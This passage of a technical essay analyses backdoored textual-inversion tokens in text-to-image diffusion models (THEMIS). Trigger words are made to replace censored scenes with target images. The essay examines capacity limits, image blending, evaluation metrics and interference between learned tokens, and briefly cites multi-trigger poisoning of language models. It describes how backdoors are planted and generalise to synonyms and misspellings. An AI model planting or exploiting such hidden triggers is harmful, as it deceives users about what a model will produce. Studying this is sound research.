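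The backdoor seems to make the generated images resemble the theme slightly less. On latent diffusion, the image score for ordinary prompts fell in all four cases, by 0.028 on average. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it fell in two cases and rose in the other two, for an average drop of 0.009. The text score changed by less than 0.01 in every case.

Differences this small may not mean much. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, the first version of the same work, report several other tokens for the Eiffel Tower. The image score for ordinary prompts was 0.638 without a backdoor, 0.611 with one trigger, 0.706 with three triggers and 0.732 with one trigger whose target was a plain logo. More triggers can hardly have improved the tower, so the score probably varies by about 0.1 from one run or set of prompts to another. (The 2023 version is not an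 independent replication. It names Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model, but most of its one-trigger figures match those that the later paper gives for latent diffusion.)

The trigger works in sentences unlike those used in training. All 24 backdoor training prompts listed in the 2023 version put the trigger directly before S*, as in "a photo of a trigger S*". Yet protection was 99% to 100% for five other arrangements, including "on fire, a photo of a S*" and "Fire, S*". Protection was still 96% after Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 itself with LoRA on sexual images.

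### From single words to groups of synonyms

A user who finds that "on fire" gives a teapot can try "aflame" or "fiery" instead, but some of these words set off the backdoor even if the seller never listed them. Wu and colleagues censored one word and then tested synonyms that were not used in training. The cosine similarity between the text encoder's outputs for each synonym and for the censored word ranged from about 0.66 to 0.76. As similarity increased, the pictures looked more like the target and protection success rose from 86% to 100%. Misspellings such as "Fyre" and "Neked" had protection success of 89% to 95%.

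A trigger thus covers a region around a word. THEMIS makes use of this when it groups the censored words by vector similarity and gives each group its own target image. The words in a group can share a link to that image because the encoder gives them similar vectors.

In the 2023 version, Wu and colleagues report that the triggers competed with the theme during training, and that the token became much less editable unless each trigger had a separate target. They give no scores for this comparison. Using the same teapot for every group would leave the vector only one extra picture to hold, but it would also make a separate response to each trigger unnecessary, which is a likely explanation for the lost editability. If "burning", "rebellion" and "doomed" all have the same teapot as their target, a vector that produces a teapot whatever the other words are will fit all three. Adding "in the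 snow" may then produce a teapot too. With three different targets, the vector has to produce a different picture for each trigger, so its effect must depend on the other words.

In the main test with several triggers, one token for a single theme had three groups, each with its own target:

| Group of triggers | Protection success |
|---|---|
| burning, fire, fiery and similar | 96% |
| rebell, kickup, chaos and similar | 94% |
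| doomed, ruined, catastrophic and similar | 100% |

Each group could produce its own target, and "an art work of S*" and "an app icon of a S*" still worked. The 2023 version had already put three single words with separate targets into one token, with a combined protection success of 99%. Two of those words were "on fire" and "burning", which made the task harder because words with similar vectors had to produce different pictures.

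However, the targets blended in some pictures, which showed an alarm clock or an elephant statue in the shape of a red teapot. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the vector's limited capacity, which they think makes training settle on an average of the images. They accept the blends because a teapot-shaped clock still doesn't show anything forbidden.

### Two to eight groups

Wu and colleagues then increased the number of groups from two to eight and used one, two or three vectors for the token. Each group had 8 to 15 synonyms, so the longest lists contained between 64 and 120 words. All of these tests used latent diffusion. The results appear only as curves:

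| Measure | Range of the axis | Trend as groups increase |
|---|---|---|
| Image score, ordinary prompts | 0.4 to 0.9 | falls |
| Text score, ordinary prompts | 0.20 to 0.30 | falls |
| Protection success | 94% to 100% | stays high |

With the triggers present, image scores fall between 0.44 and 0.56 and text scores between 0.16 and 0.24. For ordinary prompts, tokens with three vectors had higher image scores than tokens with one, and about the same text scores. In a 2025 talk about the paper, Wu and colleagues described this as stronger overall performance with more vectors. They recommend using several vectors for long lists of triggers. The stable text scores are a little surprising, because Kim, Shin and colleagues found that adding vectors to an ordinary token made images follow the prompt less well.

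These curves are the best evidence that triggers interfere with the theme. If Wu and colleagues trained these tokens by random draws, as they recommend for latent diffusion, the theme received about 50,000 training examples in every run, so a lack of training on the tower can't explain why its likeness fell.

Having fewer examples per trigger could well explain poor target images. A single trigger gets about 50,000 examples, but when 64 to 120 triggers share the embedding, each gets only about 400 to 800. Synonyms help one another, so it may be better to compare groups, but each of eight groups still gets only about 6,000 examples. The curves do not include likeness to the target images, so it is unknown whether the targets got worse.

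### Why protection success cannot measure capacity

Protection success is the share of pictures from a censored prompt that people judge not to match that prompt. Wu and colleagues asked 100 people aged 21 to 30 questions such as whether a picture represents "a photo of * on fire". They mixed in harmless pictures to hide the purpose of the survey. In their example, a prompt for a naked person produces eight pictures. Five show a red teapot, two show properly clothed people and one shows a naked body, so the score is seven out of eight.

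The two clothed people count as successes although no planted link produced them. For one trigger, protection success is

$$P=h+r$$

where $h$ is the share of pictures that show the assigned target and $r$ is the share that show neither the target nor the censored scene. Only $h$ is evidence of a link. The rest, $r$, includes blends of several targets, a tower without fire, a fire without a tower, and plain failures. A vector of random numbers would have $h=0$ and still score close to 100%.

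Several of the experiments show how large $r$ can be. In the sexual-images case on Stable Diffusion 2.1, ordinary tokens reached 47% even though they have no planted target. The backdoor raised this to 97%.

In the 2023 version, Wu and colleagues also used the theme images themselves as the target images. They trained the token to produce the same Eiffel Tower with or without "on fire" in the prompt, so it had no second image to store. Protection success was still 67%. Images made with the trigger were very similar to the theme images, with an image score of 0.90, so most of the protected ones must have been towers that were not on fire. The token had become worse at following prompts in general, with a text score of 0.222 for ordinary prompts, compared with 0.258 when the target was a plain logo.

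Damaging a backdoored vector can raise its protection score. Wu and colleagues added random noise to one, with a standard deviation between 0.4 and 1.2. At the lower noise levels, the teapot degraded more than the tower, and protection success dropped to about 93%. At a standard deviation of around 1.0, the likeness to the tower fell sharply, and protection success rose again. In the test with synonyms, some words failed to produce the target but still had acceptable protection. Wu and colleagues suspect that the backdoor had also made the token harder to edit with words close to the trigger.

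Protection success is a sensible measure for a seller who wants to prevent pictures of a burning tower, because all of these outcomes are acceptable to the seller. But it does not measure how many links a vector holds. The 94% to 100% success with eight groups could come from eight working links, a few blurred ones, or a token that has lost much of its ability to combine with other words. Likeness to the target image is a better measure of the links. Wu and colleagues report a likeness of 0.68 to 0.75 for single triggers, but they do not report it for the tests in which several triggers share a vector.

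Related research usually keeps these outcomes apart. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes separate measures for whether a concept is gone and for whether the model still works, and *Mosaic* (2026) scores removal, preserved content and image quality separately. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, had the language model GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about each picture. One backdoor they tested, an earlier attack that also uses textual inversion, replaces dogs with cats. The cat appeared in 88.7% of pictures, but only 30.3% of the other details in the prompt survived. With protection success as the only measure, that loss would be invisible. (Lin and colleagues call their measure of surviving details the preservation success rate and abbreviate it to PSR, the same abbreviation that Wu and colleagues use for protection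 success.)

Triggers can evidently also interfere with one another in much larger systems, where they share hundreds of millions of weights. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight simulated attackers, one after another, plant links between triggers and target images in the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5. An attack succeeded only if the assigned target appeared. As the number of links rose from 50 to 500, the success rate of an older method that alters the text encoder fell from 74.2% to 62.7%. Another older method kept producing its targets, but the share of ordinary prompts that worked dropped from 83.2% to 59.1%. The success rate of Wang and colleagues' own method, designed to limit interference, fell only from 98.8% to 97.5%. All three methods were applied to the same model, so the differences came from the choice of triggers and the way of training.

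### Competition with the theme

The balance between tower and teapot depends partly on how often each appears in training. Wu and colleagues used one trigger and varied $\beta$, the share of theme examples, from 0.1 to 0.9. A higher share clearly improved the likeness to the tower in ordinary prompts, and weakened the backdoor to a lesser extent. They conclude that a vector learns a backdoor easily. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the tower has to look right in many settings, while the target only has to replace it.

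A wider variety of training prompts can also make the model ignore more of the prompt. Ordinary textual inversion pairs the same pictures with both "a photo of a clean S*" and "a photo of a dirty S*", so training favors a vector that makes the model ignore the other words. When Wu and colleagues replaced their small set of prompts with the full list of CLIP templates, the image score of an ordinary token rose and its text score fell sharply. Increasing the number of random changes to the captions had the same effect on a token with three triggers.

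Using more varied prompts for the backdoor causes a different problem. In another test, Wu and colleagues expanded the set of prompts containing the trigger but not the theme prompts. The generated images looked less like the tower, and arbitrary words began to set off the backdoor. Training had paired the teapot with so many different sentences that the exact wording, including the trigger, mattered less. To avoid this, they randomly change only the captions without a trigger.

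Adding triggers has a similar effect, because each one brings new sentences. In the 2023 version, Wu and colleagues used the theme images as the target for lists of up to eight words, and the text score declined gradually as the list grew. That test added no new images for the token to store, so the decline came from the prompts. A long list can therefore damage a token that still has room for more images. This may also partly explain the falling text scores in the test with two to eight groups.

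### What the separate vectors hold

When a token has several vectors, a user might try to get rid of the backdoor by deleting one of them. Wu and colleagues tested this with tokens of two and three vectors:

| Vectors in the token | Vectors kept | Image score, ordinary prompts | Text score, ordinary prompts | Text score with trigger | Protection success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first | 0.569 | 0.278 | 0.291 | 94% |
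| 2 | second | 0.533 | 0.290 | 0.277 | 91% |
| 3 | first and second | 0.522 | 0.275 | 0.283 | 97% |
| 3 | first and third | 0.535 | 0.269 | 0.241 | 99% |
| 3 | second and third | 0.541 | 0.257 | 0.228 | 98% |

Every deletion ruined the theme. The image scores of 0.52 to 0.57 are close to those of unrelated pictures, so the user no longer gets a usable image of the Eiffel Tower. The high protection success is again partly due to this damage.

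Wu and colleagues used sample pictures made with the trigger to work out what each of the three vectors contributed. The first held the shape of the theme, the second held mainly colour, pattern and texture, and the third held the background of the target image. The training loss does not assign these roles, so the division must have emerged during training.

The evidence for such a neat division is thin, since it consists of a few pictures. Deleting a vector also changes how the text encoder processes the remaining ones. If deleting the first vector removes the shape, that vector was necessary for drawing it, but the other two may have held part of the information.

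Wu and colleagues also report that the target image can still appear after a vector is deleted, even though the theme is lost. The text scores suggest that this depends on which vector is missing. With the trigger, an intact one-vector backdoored token scored 0.206, because a teapot doesn't match a prompt about fire. Without the first or second of three vectors, the score stayed fairly low, at 0.228 and 0.241. Without the third, it rose to 0.283, above the 0.253 of an ordinary token on the same model. The pictures made without the third vector probably show a fire more often than a teapot, though not a burning Eiffel Tower. This fits with the third vector holding part of the target image, and suggests that the link to the target was spread unevenly over the three vectors.

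## Whether blended images show a capacity limit

Wu and colleagues explain the teapot-shaped clock and elephant by the size of the learned vector. Their argument has five steps:

1. The vector has only 1,280 numbers, so it is far less flexible than a whole network.
2. Training makes it fit many images at once.
3. It cannot capture every detail of all of them.
4. The loss is then lowest at an "average" of the images, so the images fuse.
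5. The list of triggers therefore has to be short.

The blends fit this argument but are weak evidence for it, because a vector with plenty of room could produce the same pictures.

The vector length of 1,280 is correct for the original latent diffusion model, but the Stable Diffusion models that Wu and colleagues name use shorter vectors. The "many images" in the three-trigger test are eleven pictures, five of the theme and two of each target. Whether eleven is too many depends on how much of the vector each picture uses, which Wu and colleagues did not measure. The fixed model can already draw a teapot, so the vector mainly has to select that object, and selecting one of 1,000 familiar objects takes only about ten bits. Even a small vector may still have room, since Kuratov and colleagues got a language model to reproduce a long passage from a single vector.

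### An average without a shortage of numbers

Suppose that a picture is a single number. The theme is 0 and gets half of the training, and three triggers have the targets 3, 6 and 9, with a sixth of the training each. If the model cannot tell any of the prompts apart, it has to give the same output $x$ to all of them, and the expected loss is

$$\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac16\big[(x-3)^2+(x-6)^2+(x-9)^2\big]=(x-3)^2+12$$

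The best output is 3, the weighted mean, which also happens to be one of the targets. A longer vector would not help, because the model would still give the same output for every prompt. An average can therefore come from a failure to separate the triggers, whatever the vector's length.

The blends that Wu and colleagues describe do not look like this average, which would be half Eiffel Tower. They mix only the targets, so the model must have separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one. If it could do that but could not tell the triggers apart, the best outputs would be 0 for ordinary prompts and 6 for all three triggers, and the loss would fall from 12 to 3. That overstates the confusion between triggers, since the clock and the elephant remained recognisable. Both also took on the teapot's shape, whereas an even average would not favour any target.

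Diffusion training does not favour an average picture anyway. If the training pictures are $x_j$ with shares $p_j$, the best estimate of the clean picture behind a noisy one, $x$, is

$$\hat x_0(x,\sigma)=\sum_j w_j\,x_j,\qquad w_j\propto p_j\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) derives this for equal shares. The estimate is an average, but its weights depend on the noisy picture. In the example above, it is close to 3 when the noise is very strong. At $\sigma=1$, with a noisy value of 6.2, it is 6.04, so the sampler is already settling on the target 6. *Video prediction using score-based conditional density estimation* (2024) works through a similar case with two points, in which the sampler ends at one point or the other depending on where it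 starts. An ideal denoiser that could not tell the prompts apart would thus draw the tower half the time and each target a sixth of the time, without blending them.

The fixed denoiser is not ideal in this sense, because textual inversion cannot retrain it for the new mixture of pictures. If the text signal lies between the signals for two objects, the denoiser may well draw a hybrid. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, tested this with 1,000 random pairs of nouns on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They encoded "a photo of a" with each noun, mixed the two encodings in varying proportions and generated ten images from each mixture. They counted a pair as blended if CLIP detected both nouns in at least two of the ten images. The share of pairs that passed was 62% with equal proportions and 39%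 across all proportions. Some images showed both things in one scene, such as a calf in a cave, while others merged them, as in an armoured spider. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also cautions that such a mixture may not give a true hybrid.

Matsuhira and colleagues did not train any vectors, so the fused images in their experiment could not have come from a trained vector reaching its capacity. Their result supports part of step 4, since an in-between signal often produces a fused image. It does not explain why a vector trained on several triggers would produce an in-between signal.

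Diffusion models can also interpolate without any text. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained one on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Some of its samples fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. These samples became rarer with more training data, and also when the last cluster was moved from 3 to 4. They attribute the samples to the network's smooth approximation of a function that should jump sharply between clusters. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, derives a similar effect mathematically. This kind of interpolation is probably a minor cause of the teapot-shaped elephant, because it occurs between close neighbours and a teapot and an elephant are not very similar.

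Pictures also become blurred and distorted when the links share an image model's weights instead of a single token. As Wang and colleagues added links with common backdoor methods, the distortion increased and attention became more diffuse. They blame conflicting targets for the same concept and overlapping attention maps. The distortion occurred despite hundreds of millions of weights, so similar distortion with a single token does not prove that its 1,280 numbers are too few.

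### A shortage of numbers without an average

Now suppose that the model can tell all the prompts apart and that its output for each is linear in the learned vector $v$. If getting a picture right means fixing 300 numbers, prompt $i$ adds 300 equations:

$$A_i\,v=b_i,\qquad v\in\mathbb{R}^{1280}$$

Here $b_i$ holds the desired values and $A_i$ describes how the model responds to the vector in that prompt. With 1,280 unknowns, the system normally has a solution for four prompts, which give 1,200 equations, but not for five, which give 1,500. The vector can then hold the theme and three triggers but not a fourth.

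This is a true capacity limit, but exceeding it with five prompts would make each picture slightly wrong and still distinct, rather than merge all five into one. With random targets, the best compromise for five prompts leaves about 15% of the squared error, since $1-1280/1500\approx0.15$. For the theme and eight triggers, the remaining error would be about 53%.

The result depends on the invented figure of 300 numbers fixed by each picture. If each picture fixed only 100, twelve prompts would fit. A vector of 768 numbers would fit two prompts at 300 numbers each and seven at 100. To show that three triggers are too many, Wu and colleagues would need to know how many independent constraints a target places on the vector.

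### What a real encoder can do with one vector

A real text encoder differs from both examples. It receives the trigger words, so it can respond to them. It is also nonlinear, so counting equations does not tell us the limit. For example, a nonlinear function can recover two four-digit numbers from one eight-digit number.

One fixed vector can make a network's behaviour depend on a trigger. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained a vector and added it at the last position of every prompt given to a language model. The model then changed its behaviour only when a trigger was present, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples like those in training. The vector seems to work by changing what the last position attends to, so that it picks up any trigger present. When the researchers restored the original attention queries in all the layers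 from the vector onwards, the trigger no longer changed the model's behaviour. They tested only one behaviour, and it did not carry over well to other kinds of questions.

A network can also limit what a vector does in ways that more storage would not fix. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which one vector can produce only rank-one linear maps. Such a map cannot swap two words, turning $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$, unless $x=y$ or $x=-y$. Because of how the network uses the vector, it cannot produce both mappings even if it has thousands of dimensions.

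Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, prove a more general limit for vectors trained in front of a fixed transformer's input. Let $m_p$ be the number of trained vectors, $k$ the number of inputs that must each give a chosen output, and $m$ the number of vectors in each output. The share of possible output lists that training can reach shrinks exponentially once

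$$k>\frac{m_p}{m}\cdot\frac{\log(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)}$$

where $r$ is the largest vector length, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error and $L$ a bound on how strongly the output can react to the input. For example, with $r=30$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $L=1{,}000$, the threshold for one trained vector and one output vector is about five. The number of dimensions does not appear in it, because longer vectors also give each output more numbers to get right.

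This limit grows in proportion to the number of vectors, which fits the advice to use more vectors for long lists. But it applies to reproducing arbitrary outputs to a set precision, while a seller of the Eiffel Tower token needs only a rough teapot. $L$ may also be enormous in a real encoder, which would make the limit very loose. For a transformer with a single layer, Meyer and colleagues prove that most pairs of outputs are unreachable from two inputs that share a token, however many vectors one trains. This stricter result does not apply directly to real text encoders, which have many layers.

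The closest estimate of how many links one vector can hold comes from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They study a small transformer that answers questions about $N$ subjects, each with $R$ relations such as birthplace and occupation. A subject corresponds to S\*, a relation to a trigger and the answer to a target image. They prove that vectors of

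$$d=6R\log N+1$$

numbers are enough. Each subject's vector contains its $R$ answers side by side, and a small network picks out the one that the relation asks for. With 1,000 possible answers and logarithms to base 2, a link takes about 60 numbers, so 1,280 numbers have room for 21 links.

In the paper's experiments, the dimension that ordinary training needed grew with $R$ and $N$ as predicted. When the trained network was frozen and the subjects were given suitable new vectors, it correctly answered questions about entirely new sets of facts. Textual inversion likewise adds information to a fixed network through a vector alone. But the network in the experiments had learned to use a relation to select part of a subject's vector, while CLIP never learned to use "on fire" in that way. A well-suited network could therefore read 21 links from such a vector, but Stable Diffusion may read far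 fewer.

### Other explanations for the blends

Under the random-draw training described earlier, each of $N$ triggers gets $1/(2N)$ of the examples, which is half with one trigger, a sixth with three and a sixteenth with eight. Out of 100,000 examples, each of three triggers gets about 16,700, not far short of the 20,000 that Gal and colleagues used for a whole concept. A shortage of examples is therefore a poor explanation for blends with three triggers, but a better one with eight. With eight triggers, errors on the theme also count eight times as much as errors on any one trigger, and longer training would not change that.

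Training may also stop at a poor solution when a better one exists. In the watermarking experiments of Feng and colleagues, improving only the training method made most messages readable from a vector of the same size. A similar improvement might separate the clock from the teapot.

Longer lists also add more varied sentences, and Wu and colleagues found that this variety can let arbitrary words activate the backdoor. One trigger may then produce part of another trigger's target.

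An overlong vector could have much the same effect, and the THEMIS loss does not limit the vector's length. Kim and colleagues found that CLIP's encoder changes the direction of overlong vectors less than that of normal ones, so the signal from S\* may hardly change with the trigger. The model would then be closer to the example in which it cannot tell the triggers apart. However, they measured this in CLIP, and the latent diffusion model's BERT-style encoder may behave differently.

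Similar triggers are the most plausible cause in the 2023 experiment, in which "on fire" and "burning" had different targets. In the linear example, subtracting the equations for two triggers gives

$$\lVert v\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert b_2-b_1\rVert}{\lVert A_2-A_1\rVert}$$

If the encoder processes two triggers almost identically, the denominator is small, so the vector must be very long to produce different pictures. Triggers that differ a tenth as much need a vector up to ten times as long. Near-synonyms can therefore cause problems well before the vector runs out of dimensions, and may also make it too long.

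Backdoors tend to spread to neighbouring words, in THEMIS and elsewhere. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that a language model trained to react to "James Bond" also reacted to "Jim Bond", though much less to "Bond James". This spread is harmful when synonyms have different targets.

The later THEMIS paper groups synonyms under one target and still reports blends, which would count against this explanation. But both versions describe the same teapot-shaped clock and elephant in almost the same words, so they may be reporting the same observation.

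### A better tower with three triggers

If three triggers overfilled the vector, the theme should suffer as well. The 2023 version gives these scores for ordinary prompts, with the spread in brackets where there is one:

| Triggers | Image score | Text score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 (0.179) | 0.280 (0.025) |
| One | 0.611 (0.152) | 0.269 (0.037) |
| Three | 0.706 | 0.265 |

The token with three triggers has the highest image score, although it is the one that produced the blends.

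The spreads are too wide to conclude that triggers improve the tower. If the spreads are standard deviations across images, the gap between one trigger and three is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which about 25 images per token would be enough to detect. Detecting the drop from no triggers to one would take about 300 images per token. Each row also seems to come from a single training run, and more images of the same tokens would not remove the variation between runs.

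More varied prompts could also explain the pattern. They raised the image score and lowered the text score in other tests, and the text score here falls slightly with each row. If they are the cause, any harm from limited capacity must be smaller than their effect or than the noise. We can infer little about longer lists from these scores, and the image score fell in the later test with two to eight groups.

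### What the gain from extra vectors proves

In that later test, tokens with three vectors reproduced the theme better than tokens with one. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that extra vectors make room for a longer list.

But in tests by Kim, Shin and colleagues, extra vectors also improved the likeness of ordinary tokens without any triggers, perhaps mostly by speeding up learning. Three vectors should therefore score higher than one even if a single vector can hold every link.

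The evidence for a capacity limit would be stronger if the gap in scores between one and three vectors widened as the list of triggers grew. A constant gap would suggest that extra vectors help for reasons unrelated to the triggers. In the linear example with 300 numbers per picture, one vector has room for three triggers besides the theme, two for seven and three for eleven, so each curve would stay level up to its limit and then fall. Wu and colleagues discuss the higher scores and the overall decline, but not whether the gap widens.

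### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would change the number of trained dimensions and leave everything else alone. The token would keep one position in the prompt, with a learned vector of the form

$$v=\rho\,\frac{v_0+Bu}{\lVert v_0+Bu\rVert},\qquad u\in\mathbb{R}^{k}$$

where $v_0$ is the vector of an ordinary word, $B$ a fixed random matrix and $\rho$ the normal length for the encoder's vocabulary. Training would change only the $k$ numbers in $u$, with $k$ ranging from perhaps 16 to 768. This prevents overlong vectors and keeps the number of tokens constant.

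Each training step would include one theme example and one example for each of 16 trigger words, regardless of the number of links. In a run with four links, four words would have their own target images and the other twelve would produce the theme. Every trigger would then get the same amount of training in every run, and the captions would be equally varied. Unlinked words would give the theme extra training in every run except one with 16 links, so the theme's total weight would also need adjusting.

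The researchers would first check that a token can learn each link on its own. They would then repeat every run from several random starts, with different pairings of triggers and targets, and compare unrelated triggers with near-synonyms. They would mainly measure the share of pictures that show only the assigned target, rather than protection success, because a blend counts as a protection success. As a control, they would also train a separate vector for each trigger, so that no two links share one.

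| Cause of the blends | What should reduce them |
|---|---|
| Too few numbers | More trained dimensions |
| Triggers too similar | Unrelated triggers, at the same dimension |
| Unfinished training | More steps or a different start |
| Overlong vector | Normal length, compared with an unrestricted run |
| The denoiser itself | None of these, and separate vectors also give blends |

A capacity limit would appear as a maximum number of working links that rises with $k$ but does not change with longer training. No published study seems to have tested for this in an image model. The most similar experiments come from research on document search. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) optimises the vectors directly, without a language model, and adds documents until vectors of a given dimension can no longer represent every pair of documents as a search result. *Scaling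 Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) also varies the dimension, using sizes both below and above the encoder's own.

Even if a token clearly fails at nine links, it might succeed with a different training loss. Bangachev and Bresler (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove that if every set of $k$ documents out of $n$ must be retrievable, a dimension proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is enough to separate right from wrong results as widely as any dimension could. In their training runs with 6, 18 and 30 dimensions, one loss function separated them clearly more widely than another at the same dimension. The experiment should therefore try more than one loss before attributing the failure to the vector's size.

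## How separately learned tokens interfere in one prompt

Two learned tokens in one prompt have separate vectors, so their concepts don't compete for space in either one. The tokens interact only later, in the text encoder and in cross-attention. The resulting images still often blend the two concepts, much as they did when Wu and colleagues trained multiple targets into a single vector. This is another reason not to treat blending as proof that a vector is full.

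Suppose S1 stands for a grey tabby cat, S2 stands for a brown spaniel, and the prompt asks for S1 in a red scarf next to S2 in a blue hat. The picture can go wrong in three ways. The model may leave out one pet, drawing the cat alone or next to a second cat. It may swap the attributes and put the scarf on the spaniel. Or it may merge the identities and draw a spaniel with tabby stripes.

CLIP scores can fail to reflect this interference. *MultiCompose* combines learned subjects in SDXL. Without its layout step, the picture collapsed to a single subject, but the CLIP text score was 0.912, slightly above the full method's 0.900.

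### How often subjects go missing

Lim, Won and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptSplit*, used an object detector to count missing subjects in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 500 images for each combination of learned objects, and an image passed only if the detector found every object in the prompt:

| Method | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 94.6% | 53.6% | 1.6% |
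| DreamBooth | 91.6% | 62.4% | 0.1% |
| ConceptSplit | 94.2% | 90.2% | 34.4% |

With textual inversion, adding a learned background to the two objects reduced the pass rate from 53.6% to 0.2%. The CLIP text score rose from 0.231 for one object to 0.261 for three, although almost every three-object image lacked something.

The detector identifies only the kind of object, so it still counts a spaniel with tabby stripes as a dog. Lim and colleagues also report no results for the same prompts with ordinary words, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the learned tokens. Some of it comes from the base model. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the Stable Diffusion model it built on had difficulty drawing an ordinary cat and dog together, and that the model's attention maps for the two words largely overlapped. The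 paper's method, Custom Diffusion, had the same difficulty with a learned cat and a learned dog.

### Tokens that never meet in training

Textual inversion trains one token, S1, on photographs of a cat and another, S2, on photographs of a dog. The loss falls when S1 reproduces the cat. No training picture contains both animals, so the loss does not rise if S1 would also put a cat where the dog should be in a prompt that uses both tokens.

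Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-confusing Generation of Customized Concepts in Diffusion Models*, consider this the main cause of confusion. CLIP's text encoder learned ordinary words by comparison, with a loss of the form

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp s(p,q)}{\sum_{q'}\exp s(p,q')}$$

where $s$ is similarity, $p$ is a caption, $q$ is its picture and $q'$ runs over the pictures in the batch. The loss is low only if the caption fits its own picture better than it fits the others. Learned tokens skip this stage. Two learned characters often even start from the same word, such as "man", and nothing in the training pushes them apart.

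Lin and colleagues describe confusion both between concepts and within a single concept. In their examples, other methods merged the faces of two characters. These methods also made one character's top the same blue as his trousers, an error that can occur with only one learned token.

In one experiment, prompts paired the ordinary word "cat" with other words, and a detector checked whether both things appeared. Stable Diffusion rarely confused a cat with an octopus, whose vector is far from that of "cat", but often confused it with things whose vectors are close. However, words with similar vectors also tend to name animals that look alike, so the correlation does not establish that moving two vectors apart would stop the confusion.

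### Influence beyond a token's own position

Attention in CLIP's text encoder reaches only earlier positions, so in "a photo of S1 and S2" the output for S2 can contain information about the cat (S1), but the output for S1 contains nothing about the dog (S2). The six tokens and the start and end markers fill eight of the 77 positions. The other 69 hold padding, which comes last, so its outputs can contain information about both pets.

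*Multi-Concept T2I-Zero* (Tunanyan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed that this padding affects the picture. In one example, Stable Diffusion drew a pot mainly from the padding positions, while the word "pot" received little attention. *LatexBlend* (2025) also describes information about a learned concept as spread over all positions of the encoded prompt. According to *TIE* (2026), signals inside CLIP's text encoder can indicate that an object is likely to go missing and how firmly an attribute is tied to its object.

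Cross-attention provides a second route for interference. If a location on the spaniel's head gives 60% of its attention weight to the dog's token, S2, and 30% to the cat's token, S1, it also takes in information about the cat. Separating the attention maps would prevent this, but it would not remove information about the cat that the encoder had already mixed into S2.

Learned tokens seem to make the overlap worse. *TARA* (2025) found that the rare tokens for learned subjects often spread their attention over the whole image, while class words such as "dog" concentrate on a compact region. Lim and colleagues measured how quickly attention becomes focused during denoising. The entropy of the attention map for "dog" fell by an average of 0.0036 per step with ordinary words, but by only 0.0009 with textual inversion.

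They suspected that learned embeddings disturb the keys in cross-attention, which determine where a token acts, so they trained a LoRA that changes only the values. Attention then became focused almost as quickly as with ordinary words, and likeness for two objects was 0.566, compared with 0.482 for textual inversion. Keeping the keys intact may therefore help likeness, but the detector still found both objects in only 55.0% of images and all three in 1.2%, almost the same as with textual inversion.

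### One concept dominates

When a prompt names two animals, one often dominates the image. Tunanyan and colleagues found that it is often the one named first. To find the cause, they swapped the two animals' word vectors in a prompt with a cat and a dog. Doing this before the text encoder made the other animal dominant, but doing it after the encoder changed nothing. The second result was inevitable, because cross-attention adds up the tokens' contributions without regard to their order.

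Reversing the position vectors did not change which animal dominated either. The encoder's one-way attention is therefore a more likely cause than the position vectors. The dominant word's vector was often longer than the other one when it left the encoder, so Tunanyan and colleagues tried shortening it as a simple correction. (This length is separate from the length of the learned vector before the encoder, which *Directional Textual Inversion* limits.)

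Factors other than word order also affect which concept dominates. Lin and colleagues report that "a photo of a cat and a pug" tends to produce two pugs, although the pug comes second, and they attribute this to a bias in the model's original training data. A learned token can also dominate an ordinary word, as part of the semantic collapse described earlier. Nguyen and colleagues found that when a prompt combines a learned token for a man with another person, the other person often has a face similar to his.

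### Contrasting and correcting the embeddings

Lin and colleagues tried to supply the missing comparison. They cut each character out of its few photographs, combined the cut-outs with generated people, animals and clothes, and did the same with labelled parts such as hats and hair. They fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on these pictures with a contrastive loss. In a second stage, they trained the token embeddings and one LoRA for all the characters on pictures of two characters side by side.

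The test used 18 characters, nine of them from live-action films or series and nine animated. The scores are CLIP scores on a different scale from the cosines used earlier:

| Method | Text score, one character | Text score, several | Image score, one character | Image score, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.604 | 0.507 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| Textual inversion with the contrastive method | 0.631 | 0.528 | 0.751 | 0.726 |
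| Full method | 0.630 | 0.599 | 0.787 | 0.761 |

Adding the contrastive method to textual inversion improved pictures of one character at least as much as pictures of several. From one character to several, the text score fell by 0.097 without the method and by 0.103 with it. The method produced better tokens, but there is no sign in these scores that it reduced the interference between them.

The full method reduced the drop to 0.031. The drop was still below 0.04 when Lin and colleagues left out either the side-by-side pictures or the cut-outs of whole characters, so neither kind of picture explains the improvement by itself. The full method also changes the image model's weights, so its result does not show what separate vectors can achieve on a fixed model.

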